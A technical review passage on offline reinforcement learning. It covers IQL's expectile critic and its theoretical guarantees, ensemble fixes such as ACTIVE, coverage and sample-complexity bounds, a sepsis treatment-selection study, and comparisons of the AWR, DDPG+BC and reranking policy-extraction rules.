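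Kostrikov and colleagues rejected this design for IQL because it can't distinguish a good continuation from a lucky one. At ENQ's default of $\tau=0.8$, the earlier gamble between 0 and 10 is valued at 8, which is still higher than the certain 7. ENQ also isn't strictly in-sample, since it bootstraps from an action that the actor proposes.

Ghanem and Ghogho proved bounds on both sides of this trade-off. In a deterministic environment, the exact solution never exceeds the true optimal values, and raising $\tau$ never lowers it. In a random environment, let $\mu$ be the expected discounted loss from the suboptimal logged actions inside the target, and $\sigma$ the target's standard deviation when the bootstrap values are optimal. One exact update at the optimal values then has a bias of at most

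$$-\mu + \frac{2\tau-1}{2(1-\tau)}\,\sigma.$$

The factor in front of $\sigma$ is 1.5 at $\tau=0.8$, 4 at 0.9 and 49 at 0.99. A moderate expectile can offset some pessimism about the logged continuations, but an extreme one can lead to large overestimates based on lucky outcomes.

In their experiments, agents trained offline for a million updates and then online for a million steps. An upper expectile had the best average in 10 of 12 configurations when compared with ordinary squared error. On one task with three cubes, it raised success from 0% to 64.5%. Performance with $\tau=0.99$ was brittle on a giant ant maze. This fits the concern about extreme expectiles, although sampling noise can cause such brittleness even without random transitions.

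Another experiment tested the effect of luck directly by adding noise to the actions that the robot executed in a cube task. At the strongest noise level, ENQ succeeded 59.0% of the time, compared with 48.4% for the squared error. The best setting, $\tau=0.95$ with a penalty for disagreement between critics, reached 89.3%, but the same penalty hurt performance at lower expectiles. So the optimism is manageable, at least in one task with four seeds and a million steps of online practice to correct mistakes.

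ENQ also did much better than an $n$-step version of IQL on two tasks, but this is limited evidence about IQL itself. The baseline fitted $V$ to an upper expectile of the $n$-step outcomes, so it mixed luck with good actions, as ENQ does. It also used ENQ's settings without retuning.

#### State values alone

*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, drops $Q$ altogether. It trains a humanoid robot on its own attempts, on corrections by human operators, and on videos of people doing the tasks. The videos contain no robot actions, so a critic $Q(s,a)$ would have nothing to take as $a$. The method therefore fits $V(s)$ directly to an upper expectile of

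$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{t+H-1} + \gamma^H V(s_{t+H}).$$

These targets come only from recorded experience, so unseen actions can't inflate them, but lucky outcomes can. Suppose a state's log contains the gamble and the certain 7 equally often. The best average any policy can achieve there is 7, but the 0.9-expectile of the outcomes is 8.67. IQL gives 6.8 because it averages each action's outcomes before taking the expectile.

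*ROVE* reports results competitive with IQL on AntMaze, but AntMaze has no random transitions, so it can't reveal this problem. On the real robot, success rose over three rounds of training from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. Each round also added new data, so the expectile accounts for an unknown part of the gain.

One ablation hints at how the method handles misleading data. When a human operator takes over, the first movements are often hesitant, and the training labels include a penalty that separates them from the real recovery. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, so that the hesitant movements counted as recovery, reduced whiteboard success from 65% to 50% at the same target length. The paper's explanation is that the upper expectile turns such labelling noise into optimistic values. This is plausible, but each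 setting had only twenty trials, so the difference is just three successful trials.

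## What does in-sample learning guarantee, and under which conditions?

Under ideal conditions, IQL's values approach the best return achievable with in-support actions. The short proof makes these conditions clear, but real datasets meet none of them exactly, so it matters how much of the result still holds when each one fails.

### The theorem

For a given $\tau$, let $V_\tau$ and $Q_\tau$ be the values that exactly minimise IQL's two losses in every state. They satisfy

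$$V_\tau(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\tau}_{a\sim\beta}\, Q_\tau(s,a), \qquad Q_\tau(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, V_\tau(s'),$$

where $\mathbb{E}^{\tau}$ is the $\tau$-expectile over the behaviour policy's actions. Let $V^*_\beta$ be the value of the best policy that takes only in-support actions. Kostrikov and colleagues proved that:

- raising $\tau$ never lowers $V_\tau$ in any state;
- $V_\tau$ never exceeds $V^*_\beta$;
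- $V_\tau$ approaches $V^*_\beta$ as $\tau$ approaches 1.

The values don't fall as $\tau$ rises. If we start from $V_\tau$ and raise $\tau$ at the first decision only, the value can't fall, because a higher expectile of the same numbers is never lower. If we then raise $\tau$ at the second decision too, the numbers that enter the first expectile can't fall, so neither can the value. Repeating this for all later decisions gives the values for the higher $\tau$.

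An expectile is a weighted average of the action values in a state, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Taking the highest value at every decision gives $V^*_\beta$, which is therefore the upper bound.

$V_\tau$ increases with $\tau$ and is bounded above, so it converges as $\tau$ approaches 1. In every state, the limit must equal the value of the best in-support action. An expectile is the point where the deviations of higher values, weighted by $\tau$, balance the deviations of lower values, weighted by $1-\tau$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the weighted deviations of lower values vanish. If the limit were below the best action's value, those of higher values would not vanish, and the two could not balance. The limit therefore solves the Bellman equation for in-support actions, whose only solution is $V^*_\beta$.

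This argument assumes a separate, exact expectile in every state, unlimited data and no fitting error. Ghanem and Ghogho's analysis of ENQ also uses exact expectiles and leaves out function approximation, and they note that earlier analyses of IQL make similar simplifications. The ceiling $V^*_\beta$ also includes every action with positive probability under the behaviour policy, even one taken once in a million visits, which no realistic log would contain.

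### When τ stays below 1

A shorter version of the earlier chain of decisions shows how slowly the values can approach the limit. An agent makes five decisions in a row. At each one, 10% of the logged actions are right, and any wrong action ends the run with a return of 0. Five right actions earn 10, and there is no discounting. With unlimited data and exact fitting, the values at the first decision are:

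| | SARSA ($\tau=0.5$) | $\tau=0.9$ | $\tau=0.99$ | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the first state | 0.0001 | 0.31 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Gap between right and wrong actions | 0.001 | 0.63 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Chance that AWR picks the right action, $\eta=3$ | 10% | 42% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

All four critics rank the right action first, so an agent that always took the highest-valued action would succeed with any of them. But the SARSA critic ranks it first by only one ten-thousandth of the reward, a gap that would be lost completely in a network with a typical error of 0.05. Even with exact values, such a small gap has little effect on AWR, because its weights depend on the size of the advantage, so the actor copies the logged behavior almost unchanged.

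The ranking is correct here only because every wrong action is worth 0. If one of the wrong actions at the first decision gave a reward of 1, the critic at $\tau=0.9$ would rank it above the right action, whose estimated value is 0.63. The agent would then get 1 instead of 10, even with no fitting error.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, but the balance of pulls does. Let the best action in a state have probability $p$. In the worst case, every other action has the lowest value in the state, and the expectile falls short of the best value by this fraction of the range:

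$$\frac{(1-p)(1-\tau)}{p\,\tau + (1-p)(1-\tau)}.$$

Keeping 90% of the reward's value over all five decisions requires a $\tau$ of about 0.998. If only 1% of the logged actions were right, $\tau$ would need to be about 0.9998. Even at 0.998, the loss weights a positive error more than 400 times as heavily as a negative one.

In practice researchers choose a much lower $\tau$ because the expectile is computed from estimated values. *QHyer* (2026), a goal-reaching method with the same loss, separates the bias that a $\tau$ below 1 would cause even with exact values from the error carried over from the estimated values. Raising $\tau$ shrinks the bias but also gives more influence to the highest estimates, which are often high by chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes $\tau=0.7$ as a balance between the best observed actions and the noise of a finite sample.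 In the chain, that setting would give the first state a value of 0.004, so no single $\tau$ suits both a long chain and a noisy log.

### When the log is finite

In a finite table, the proof still works if the frequencies in the log replace the true probabilities. The result then describes an environment reconstructed from the log, in which lucky outcomes become permanent features. Suppose that a state offers many actions, each with an equal chance of returning 0 or 10, and the log contains each action once. The state is worth 5 whatever the agent does. A $Q$ that memorises single outcomes gives half the actions a value of 10 and the other half 0, so $V$ is 9 at $\tau=0.9$. This exceeds the theorem's upper bound for the real environment, and raising $\tau$ makes the overestimate worse.

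A finite log can also contain no reward. In the chain, one run in 100,000 succeeds, so a log of 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing no success. If it contains none, every in-sample critic assigns 0 to everything, whatever its $\tau$. Estimating the values in the table above would require a log of far more than 100,000 runs.

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this cost is general. They considered environments with $S$ states, $A$ actions per state and runs of $H$ steps, and let the designer pick the best logging policy before collecting any data. In the worst case, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum still takes a number of runs that grows as

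$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With ten actions and five decisions, the numerator is 100,000, the same as the expected wait for one success in the chain. An agent that can redirect its exploration as it learns needs exponentially fewer runs. In the worst case, even a nearly optimal logging policy needs exponentially many runs, and Xiao and colleagues don't expect a pessimistic algorithm to have a major advantage there either. They note that batch learning is tractable when either the number of states or the horizon is fixed. They also criticise the benchmarks of the time because almost all promising results came from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Good actions are common at every step in such data, but they may not be in real logs.

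#### One visit per state

Continuous states bring a different problem. With one logged action per state, a $V$ that fits each state separately turns IQL back into SARSA, whatever the $\tau$. Following the SARSA target along a recorded run then gives

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The critic has memorised the return of each recorded run, including the effects of luck, and can't combine parts of different runs. Every advantage $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is 0, so AWR weights all logged actions equally and becomes plain imitation. The theorem still holds trivially for this log, because each state has only one logged action, which is therefore the best logged action for that state.

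Any improvement over the recorded runs therefore depends on generalisation between similar states. This generalisation helps when an action that worked in one state would work equally well in similar ones.

Generalising between states can also produce errors. Suppose two logged positions in a maze are a few centimetres apart but on opposite sides of a thin wall. Walking north leads to the goal from one and into a dead end from the other. A network that treats the positions as similar will give the dead-end side too high a value, even though it trains only on logged actions. The theorem doesn't cover this error because it treats states as entirely separate. How well a trained network generalises to new states is an empirical question.

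In-sample protection also has a small gap when a recording stops at a time limit. The log contains no action for the final state, so the loss for $V$ does not cover that state. The target for the transition that leads there still uses $V(s')$, which is then an extrapolation, although the critic never evaluates an unlogged action.

### When fitting goes wrong

With exact updates, any error in the starting values shrinks toward zero, as it does for SARSA. If each round of fitting adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the total error stays below $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 times $\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$. This bound requires a limit on the error in *every* state, but training a network only minimises an average error over the log. Raising one value can also raise others through shared weights, so an initial error may grow instead of shrinking.

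Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *ACTIVE* that this happens in practice. $Q$ starts with arbitrary values, $V$ overfits the ones that are too high, and bootstrapping passes the error on to other states. On an AntMaze dataset, they trained SQL, the sparse-loss method from the previous section, with its regularisation strength reduced to $\alpha=0.1$, which has a similar effect to raising $\tau$. The critic diverged unless the value network used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and layer normalisation, which rescales their outputs. The official SQL code uses both, but the critic sometimes diverged even with them. Excluding unseen actions is therefore not enough to prevent severe overestimation.

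This is part of a broader criticism that in-sample methods are over-regularised, meaning that they stay too close to the logged behaviour when much of it is poor. Experiments with InAC, the in-sample softmax method, had already shown that IQL does badly on such data. Chen and colleagues trace the problem to both IQL's value learning and its policy extraction. With mixed data, value learning needs a high $\tau$ to filter out bad actions, but overfitting makes a high $\tau$ unstable. Policy extraction with AWR also keeps the policy close to the logged actions. This effect is stronger when $V$ overfits $Q$, because the advantages shrink towards 0 and AWR becomes closer to imitation.

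#### The remedy in ACTIVE

ACTIVE trains several $V$ networks, typically five to seven, with the same loss but different starting weights. The target for $Q$ uses the lowest of their values at the next state. If the predictions are normally distributed, the lowest of six is on average about 1.3 standard deviations below their mean, so states on which the networks disagree get lower values. This makes the targets pessimistic without evaluating unlogged actions, since all the networks evaluate the same recorded state.

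The method also replaces AWR with an actor trained to increase the critic's value of the actor's own actions, plus a weighted-imitation term. That term gets stronger when the average log-probability of the logged actions is below a target and weaker when it is above. The $Q$ and $V$ updates stay in-sample, but the actor's updates do not.

In a test on the diverse dataset for the smallest AntMaze maze, six networks made $\tau=0.99$ usable with IQL's loss, and adding networks made training at that setting more stable. The full results are more mixed. These are total scores over nine locomotion, six AntMaze and three kitchen datasets, using the average of the last ten evaluations and five seeds for the reruns and for ACTIVE:

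| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, rerun | 688.7 | 391.8 | 173.7 |
| ACTIVE with IQL's loss | 747.5 | 419.2 | 189.9 |
| SQL, rerun | 700.4 | 354.4 | 178.1 |
| SQL, published scores | 747.5 | 424.0 | 216.3 |
| ACTIVE with SQL's loss | 773.9 | 374.2 | 213.2 |

With IQL's loss, ACTIVE gained 27 points on AntMaze, but only about 4 of them came from the four medium and large mazes, where value estimates must propagate furthest and a high $\tau$ should help most. With SQL's loss, ACTIVE beat the rerun on AntMaze but scored 50 points below SQL's published total. In an ablation, the AntMaze gains came mainly from the ensemble and the locomotion gains mainly from the new actor. The ensemble clearly makes training more stable, but there is much less evidence that it improves value estimates over long distances. ACTIVE adds little training time, with a million updates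 taking 26 minutes compared with 22 for IQL.

Chen and colleagues also argue theoretically that the ensemble suppresses errors left over from the random starting values. Their argument assumes that the networks are infinitely wide and that the implicit actor stays fixed throughout training, though they acknowledge that the actor changes in the real algorithm. In their formula, the penalty is also zero at any next state that appears elsewhere in the log with its own action, because networks that fit the data exactly all agree there. In a log of unbroken runs, the penalty is therefore zero at nearly every next state. Because of these limits, the experiments are better evidence for the ensemble than the theorem is.

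### What coverage can and can't fix

Theories of offline learning with function approximation usually rely on two conditions, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) sets out:

- *All-policy concentrability*: the log covers the situations that every candidate policy would reach. The usual measure is the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often the log contains that pair.
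- *Bellman completeness*: if the network can represent some value function, it can also represent the result of one exact Bellman update to that function.

Completeness is stricter than *realizability*, which only requires that the network can represent the correct values. Enlarging the network can make completeness fail more badly, because each added function has an update that the network must also be able to represent. For IQL, a matching condition would also have to cover the expectile update. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls both realizability and completeness strong conditions and warns that violating either can lead to divergence in practice.

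Good coverage alone does not make up for weaker assumptions about the network. Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed a conjecture that concentrability and realizability are not enough, even together, to learn from a reasonable amount of data.

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) studied the simpler task of estimating the value of a given policy. They assumed that every policy's values are exactly linear in $d$ known features, and that the log covers all the features evenly. Under these assumptions, ordinary regression needs few samples when there is only one decision, but with $H$ decisions any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as $(d/2)^H$, which is 10 billion for 20 features and ten decisions.

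The example shows how the error grows. At each stage, the log covers $d/2$ ordinary states but leaves out one special state. The special state's features are a scaled sum of the ordinary states' features, so its value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times theirs when they all have the same value. Any error that the ordinary states share grows by the same factor when the learner extrapolates to the special state. One stage earlier, every ordinary state has an action that leads to that special state, so they all inherit its error, and the next extrapolation multiplies it again. After $H$ stages, a tiny uncertainty about the final reward has grown enough to hide the difference between a policy worth 0 and a policy worth 1.

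An in-sample target would not prevent this. The logged actions in the example lead to states where the log contains no action at all, so $V$ has to extrapolate there, just as it does at the end of a recording that stops early. This is less of a problem in ordinary logs, because most next states have a logged action. Wang and colleagues note that if a policy collected the data by acting, the learner can at least evaluate *that* policy, which is what a SARSA critic does.

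Raising $\tau$ makes the task harder, because the critic then evaluates the implicit actor instead of the behaviour policy. At $\tau=0.9$, the implicit actor makes no action more than nine times as likely as the behaviour policy did, but these ratios multiply along a run. In the chain, the implicit actor picks the right action 50% of the time, compared with 10% for the behaviour policy. A fully successful run is therefore 3,125 times as likely under the implicit actor as in the log, even though every action in it is in-support. Wang and colleagues also proved an upper bound for ordinary least-squares evaluation that contains a product of this kind, with one mismatch factor per step. Evaluation is feasible if that product stays small or if the features satisfy a completeness condition.

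### When offline learning beats imitation

A learner that can't rely on good values might do better to imitate the log. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares worst-case guarantees for the two approaches. It measures coverage by $C^*$, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the optimal policy visits a pair to how often the log contains it. $C^* = 1$ means the data come from the optimal policy. In the chain, $C^*$ is about 22,000, because the last right action makes up a fifth of the steps in an optimal run but only nine in a million logged steps.

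Suppose that no run can return more than 1, and that the log contains $N$ transitions over $|\mathcal{S}|$ states. With an effective horizon of $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfalls from the optimal return are at most

$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}, \qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}.$$

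The first term of the bound for cloning does not depend on $N$, because it comes from copying a policy that is not optimal. At $H=100$, even a $C^*$ of 1.01 makes this term 0.5, half of the highest possible return. The bound for offline learning falls to 0 as the log grows, though more slowly when $C^*$ is large.

When $C^*$ is exactly 1, offline learning has no advantage over cloning without further assumptions. Kumar and colleagues proved that any learner loses about $|\mathcal{S}|H/N$ in some environment, and cloning already achieves this up to logarithmic factors. The loss comes entirely from states missing from the log, where rewards recorded in other states don't help. But data from a good expert seldom have a $C^*$ of exactly 1, because people make mistakes and a robot may start from different positions when it is tested.

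Kumar and colleagues found that offline learning can have a better guarantee than cloning, even with near-expert data, when rewards are sparse or only a few states require the expert's exact action. Offline learning from sufficiently noisy data can even do better than cloning an expert when the horizon is long. They report supporting experiments in gridworlds, robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games.

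These are worst-case bounds, so they don't predict which approach will perform best on a given task. They also don't apply directly to IQL, because the offline algorithm in the bound subtracts a penalty from the reward of every state-action pair, with larger penalties for pairs that are rare in the log. IQL has no such penalty, and an upper expectile makes its values more optimistic.

### What the critic's training leaves open

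The theorem guarantees that IQL's value estimates do not exceed the best return that in-support actions could achieve. For safety, a lower bound on the trained policy's return would be more useful, and CQL aims to provide one. If the values are exact, an actor that improves on the implicit actor in every state achieves a return of at least $V_\tau$. With a fitted critic, the actor may do worse, and IQL's losses do not ensure that the estimates stay below the actor's actual return.

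The policy may also reach states that the log doesn't cover, because a sequence of slightly wrong actions can lead there even when training uses only logged actions. Neither $V$ nor the actor has training data for those states, so their outputs there depend entirely on generalisation.

Values at unlogged actions are also unreliable, as the "jump" example in the first section showed, so searching for the critic's highest value after training can bring those errors back. Chen and colleagues found that an actor that searches this way with an in-sample critic did not match EDAC on locomotion tasks. EDAC is an ensemble method that also trains on unlogged actions. They suggest that in-sample critics may generalise only in a small neighbourhood of the data.

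#### Choosing treatments for sepsis

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, designed a medical system around this limitation. Every four hours, it recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The only reward is given at the end of the stay, +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. The critic learns from intensive-care records with an expectile loss at $\tau=0.8$.

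The critic outputs a value for all 25 treatments in every state, but only the treatment that the patient received has a training target. Pei and colleagues describe the values of treatments that are rare in similar states as extrapolations. They therefore use the critic to rank only eight proposals, which may include repeats, from a language model trained to imitate clinicians. Selection also favors treatments for which the critic's two value estimates differ little.

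As controls, they replaced the language model with a small numerical imitation model and also let the critic choose among all 25 treatments. They estimated each policy's value on the records of 500 held-out patients in two ways. Fitted Q evaluation trains a new critic for the policy. The doubly robust estimate corrects that critic's predictions with recorded outcomes, weighted by the ratio of the policy's probability of giving the recorded treatment to the clinicians' probability. To limit extreme weights, they clipped each step's ratio to between 1/20 and 20.

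| Policy | Fitted Q evaluation | Doubly robust | Ratios clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.567 | 0.667 | 0% |
| Best of 8, language model | 0.685 | 0.881 | 47.1% |
| Best of 8, numerical model | 0.711 | 0.880 | 48.3% |
| Highest value among all 25 | 0.684 | 0.931 | 91.8% |
| Random among all 25, favouring high values | 0.617 | 1.136 | 18.1% |

Always choosing the treatment the critic rated highest among all 25 did not lower the estimated value, but it led to clipping at 91.8% of steps, so the records provided little check on the estimate. Pei and colleagues take this as a reason to restrict the choice. But part of the difference in clipping probably arises simply because a policy that always picks a single treatment at each step has a ratio of 0 whenever the clinician gave another, which triggers the clip. The random policy also chose among all 25 treatments, yet it had less clipping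 than either restricted policy.

None of the estimates is precise enough to support a firm conclusion. The random policy's doubly robust estimate is 1.136, although no policy can earn more than 1. The weights for the language-model system were so uneven that its 500 patients provided about as much information as two. At a second hospital, its estimated advantage over clinicians was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, which includes zero. The language model can also propose a treatment that is rare in similar patients, so its proposals do not guarantee good data for every treatment. This study did not measure any harm from letting an in-sample critic choose freely, so the argument for restricting it rests on how it learns.

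## What changes when the critic is kept and the actor objective is replaced?

IQL's low scores on recent benchmarks could come from its critic, its actor objective (AWR), or both. These causes are hard to separate in an ordinary actor-critic method. The critic's targets use the actor's actions, so changing the actor objective also changes the critic. IQL and SARSA use only logged actions in their targets, so the actor doesn't affect the critic. A researcher can therefore train one critic, freeze it, and extract several policies from it with different actor objectives. Any difference in the policies' scores then comes from the objectives.

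### Three rules for one critic

AWR imitates logged actions, weighting each by $\exp(\eta(Q-V))$. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) tested it on agents that kept acting and storing their experience in a replay buffer, so new data could add better actions to imitate, which can't happen with a fixed log.

The second rule, DDPG+BC, trains the actor to follow the critic uphill. If $\mu(s)$ is the mean action of the policy $\pi$, it maximises

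$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big( Q(s,\mu(s)) + \alpha \log \pi(a|s) \Big).$$

The second term rewards the actor for keeping logged actions likely, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Up to scaling, this is the actor objective of TD3+BC, but here the critic doesn't bootstrap from the actor.

Reranking trains no actor against the critic at all. It draws $N$ actions from a policy $\hat\beta$ that imitates the log, and takes the best of them:

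$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_N\}} Q(s,a), \qquad a_i\sim\hat\beta(\cdot|s).$$

| Rule | Where it evaluates the critic | Setting that gives plain imitation |
|---|---|---|
| AWR | At logged actions | $\eta=0$ |
| DDPG+BC | At the actor's own action, during training | Very large $\alpha$ |
| Reranking | At $N$ sampled actions, when the agent acts | $N=1$ |

Suppose that in one state the log contains torques of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 equally often, and that the critic's value rises by 1 for each unit of torque. A Gaussian actor trained with AWR learns a weighted average of the logged torques. This average is 0.37 at $\eta=10$ and cannot exceed 0.4 for any $\eta$. With a standard deviation of 1, DDPG+BC settles at $0.2+1/\alpha$, which is 0.7 at $\alpha=2$. Reranking 16 samples from a Gaussian fitted to the log gives about 0.49 on average, slightly beyond the logged range. DDPG+BC gives the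 best of the three actions if the true value keeps rising up to 0.7, but the log has no data above 0.4 in this state that would reveal a fall in value.

### The data-scaling study

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compared these rules in 15,488 training runs across eight environments, with two critics in each. Two are large ant mazes, one with a single goal and one where the agent must reach any goal it is given. Two use D4RL's medium data for Hopper and the two-legged walker. Two come from ExORL, whose logs hold 10 million transitions from agents that explored without reward, so the actions are diverse and mostly poor. The last two are robot-arm tasks, one in a simulated kitchen and one where the arm rearranges objects using only camera images.

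One critic was always IQL, and the other was SARSA or, on the tasks with many goals, contrastive RL. Contrastive RL learns to distinguish states that followed an action from randomly chosen states and, like SARSA, estimates the values of the logged behaviour.

They also varied the amounts of data for the critic and the actor separately, so a critic might learn from 10 million transitions while the actor learns from 100,000, or the reverse. They plotted the scores on a grid, which they call a data-scaling matrix, with the actor's data on the vertical axis and the critic's on the horizontal axis. If scores rise mainly along one axis, the component on that axis is the bottleneck, and more data for the other would be wasted. A diagonal pattern means that both matter.

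These scores are averaged over each whole matrix and eight seeds. They can be compared only within an environment, and they are lower than scores from full datasets would be because they include the smallest data budgets.

| Environment | Critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | Reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, any goal | IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| | Contrastive | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Ant maze, one goal | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
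| | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| | SARSA | 79 | 83 | 73 |
| ExORL walker | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| ExORL cheetah | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| D4RL Hopper | IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| | SARSA | 56 | 61 | 50 |
| D4RL walker | IQL | 73 | 81 | 68 |
| | SARSA | 79 | 84 | 81 |
| Objects from images | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| | Contrastive | 13 | 16 | 15 |

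DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 settings, counting scores within 5% of the best as equal. It had the higher average in 13, and its only clear loss was on the image task with the IQL critic. One tie was the maze where every rule scored 0 with the SARSA critic. Reranking was less consistent, beating AWR in nine settings and losing in six.

The ExORL walker shows most clearly that the actor objective matters more than the critic. Replacing AWR with DDPG+BC raised the score by 92 points with the IQL critic and 99 with the SARSA critic, while swapping these critics under either actor objective changed it by at most 5 points. In the maze with many goals, the choice of actor objective also affected how much the critic mattered. The IQL critic scored 14 points higher than the contrastive critic with AWR, but the two tied with DDPG+BC.

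Park and colleagues then fixed the strength of imitation instead of tuning it. In the same maze, the actor was the bottleneck in AWR's matrix at every value of $\eta$. For DDPG+BC, the bottleneck was the actor when $\alpha$ was large and the critic when it was small. At $\alpha=1$, DDPG+BC scored high across the matrix, even with only 100,000 transitions. On the ExORL walker, AWR did badly even at $\eta=100$, so stronger weighting did not make up for the difference.

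They concluded that the choice of extraction rule often affects performance more than the choice of value objective. The data support this for the critics they tested, but those critics are similar. IQL and SARSA differ in a single loss, and neither uses unseen actions in its targets. The value objective would have had a much larger effect if they had included a critic whose values diverged. The tuning was also uneven, because every cell used the best of three or four settings for the extraction rule, chosen by score in the simulator, while $\tau$ stayed at one value per environment. A better $\tau$ might have widened some gaps between critics.

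### Where the critic decides

In the ant maze with one goal, policies extracted from the IQL critic scored 12, 17 and 24 with the three rules, while those extracted from the SARSA critic scored 0 with all three. SARSA's values barely reflect the distant reward, and an extraction rule can't recover differences between actions that the critic hasn't learned.

Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, kept the actor objective and changed the critic. They reimplemented IQL and the one-step method in one framework, using advantage-weighted imitation to train both actors. On the four medium and large AntMaze datasets, IQL scored between 45.9 and 75.4, while the one-step method never exceeded 5.4. The 2021 comparison had a similar gap, but its scores came from different codebases. Because the gap also appears in a shared framework,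 implementation details are less likely to be the cause.

On the ExORL cheetah, however, SARSA beat IQL with every rule, and by 30 points with DDPG+BC. This is surprising because the 2021 experiments suggested that several steps of improvement help most when the data are diverse and poor. One possible reason is that $\tau=0.9$ favoured actions whose values were overestimated, but Park and colleagues did not test other settings of $\tau$.

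### Why AWR falls behind

Park and colleagues offer three explanations, which their experiments support to different degrees.

#### Actions confined to the span of the data

The mean of a Gaussian actor trained with AWR is an average of logged actions, so it stays within their convex hull. An actor trained with DDPG+BC can output actions outside the hull. On the ExORL walker, AWR's actions clustered near the centre of the action space, while those of DDPG+BC spread much further out. The best way to run may require combinations of torques that the robot seldom applied while exploring randomly.

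Staying close to the imitation policy probably explains only part of the gap. Reranking also stays close to it, yet scored 140 with the IQL critic, compared with 99 for AWR and 191 for DDPG+BC, so picking one good action instead of averaging several seems to matter too.

Staying in the convex hull of the dataset's actions also doesn't guarantee a familiar action, since the average of two ways around an obstacle can lead straight into it. Lin and colleagues measured how often trained diffusion actors left a region that should contain about 95% of an imitation actor's actions. The rate was 6.8% for imitation, 16.8% for an actor that maximised the critic, and 31.3% for one that used advantage-weighted imitation. The comparison didn't use in-sample critics, but it shows that strong weighting can move a policy towards rare actions without any gradient from the critic.

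Some newer methods keep the weighted imitation but change which actions the actor imitates. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an auxiliary policy to find a better action near each logged one, then trains the final actor to imitate these improved actions with advantage weights. The actor is no longer confined to logged actions, but the critic has to estimate the values of actions outside the log.

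#### Few effective samples

AWR's exponential weights can make it learn from very little of the logged data. Park and colleagues give the example of one transition with weight $e^{10}$ among others with weights such as $e^2$. If a batch has one transition with weight $e^{10}$ and 999 with weight $e^2$, the usual effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is 1.8. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) describes this problem in terms of uneven gradient magnitudes within a batch.

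IQL's usual cap of 100 on the weights would raise the effective size in this example to about 870. But at $\eta=10$ it would also give the same weight to every action with an advantage above 0.46, even if some of those actions are much better than others.

With $\eta=3$ and 100,000 transitions from the maze with many goals, AWR's loss was much worse on held-out data than on its training data, which is direct evidence of overfitting. Overfitting can explain why DDPG+BC often did much better when data were scarce. It explains the ExORL results less convincingly, because the full logs there were among the largest in the study.

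#### Weights that are always positive

AWR's exponential weights are always positive, so training pushes up the probability of every logged action, including the bad ones. A bad action becomes less likely only when a better action in the same or a similar state takes probability from it. If a state occurs only once in the data and the network is flexible enough to treat it separately, the best fit is to copy the logged action, whether its weight is 0.01 or 100. AWR could therefore reduce to plain imitation even if the advantages are accurate everywhere.

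DDPG+BC does not have this problem because the actor can still follow the critic's slope at the same lone action, although that slope depends on generalisation from other states. Park and colleagues describe the problem as a theoretical weakness but did not isolate it in an experiment. The overfitting result is consistent with their argument, but also with the explanation about effective samples.

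#### Combining the two objectives

*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advantage weights are harmful in themselves. Its method, TD3-AWR, adds advantage weights to ReBRAC's imitation penalty. The actor can then seek actions the critic values highly while staying close mainly to the logged actions with high advantage.

They compared the methods at many tuning budgets, where a budget is the number of test episodes a researcher may run before choosing a policy. TD3-AWR beat ReBRAC at every budget on six of nine datasets and lost at every budget on one. It beat IQL at every budget on seven. The comparison with IQL also changes the critic, because ReBRAC's critic bootstraps from its actor, so the comparison with ReBRAC is more informative. It suggests that advantage weights are useful as part of an actor's objective, and that AWR's main weakness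 is that its objective contains no other term.

### States the log does not cover

A good extraction rule does not solve the problem of new states. Park and colleagues measured the squared distance between a policy's action and an expert's on the training states, on held-out states from the same log, and on the states the policy reached when it acted. They then let IQL agents continue learning online in six D4RL tasks and tracked all three errors.

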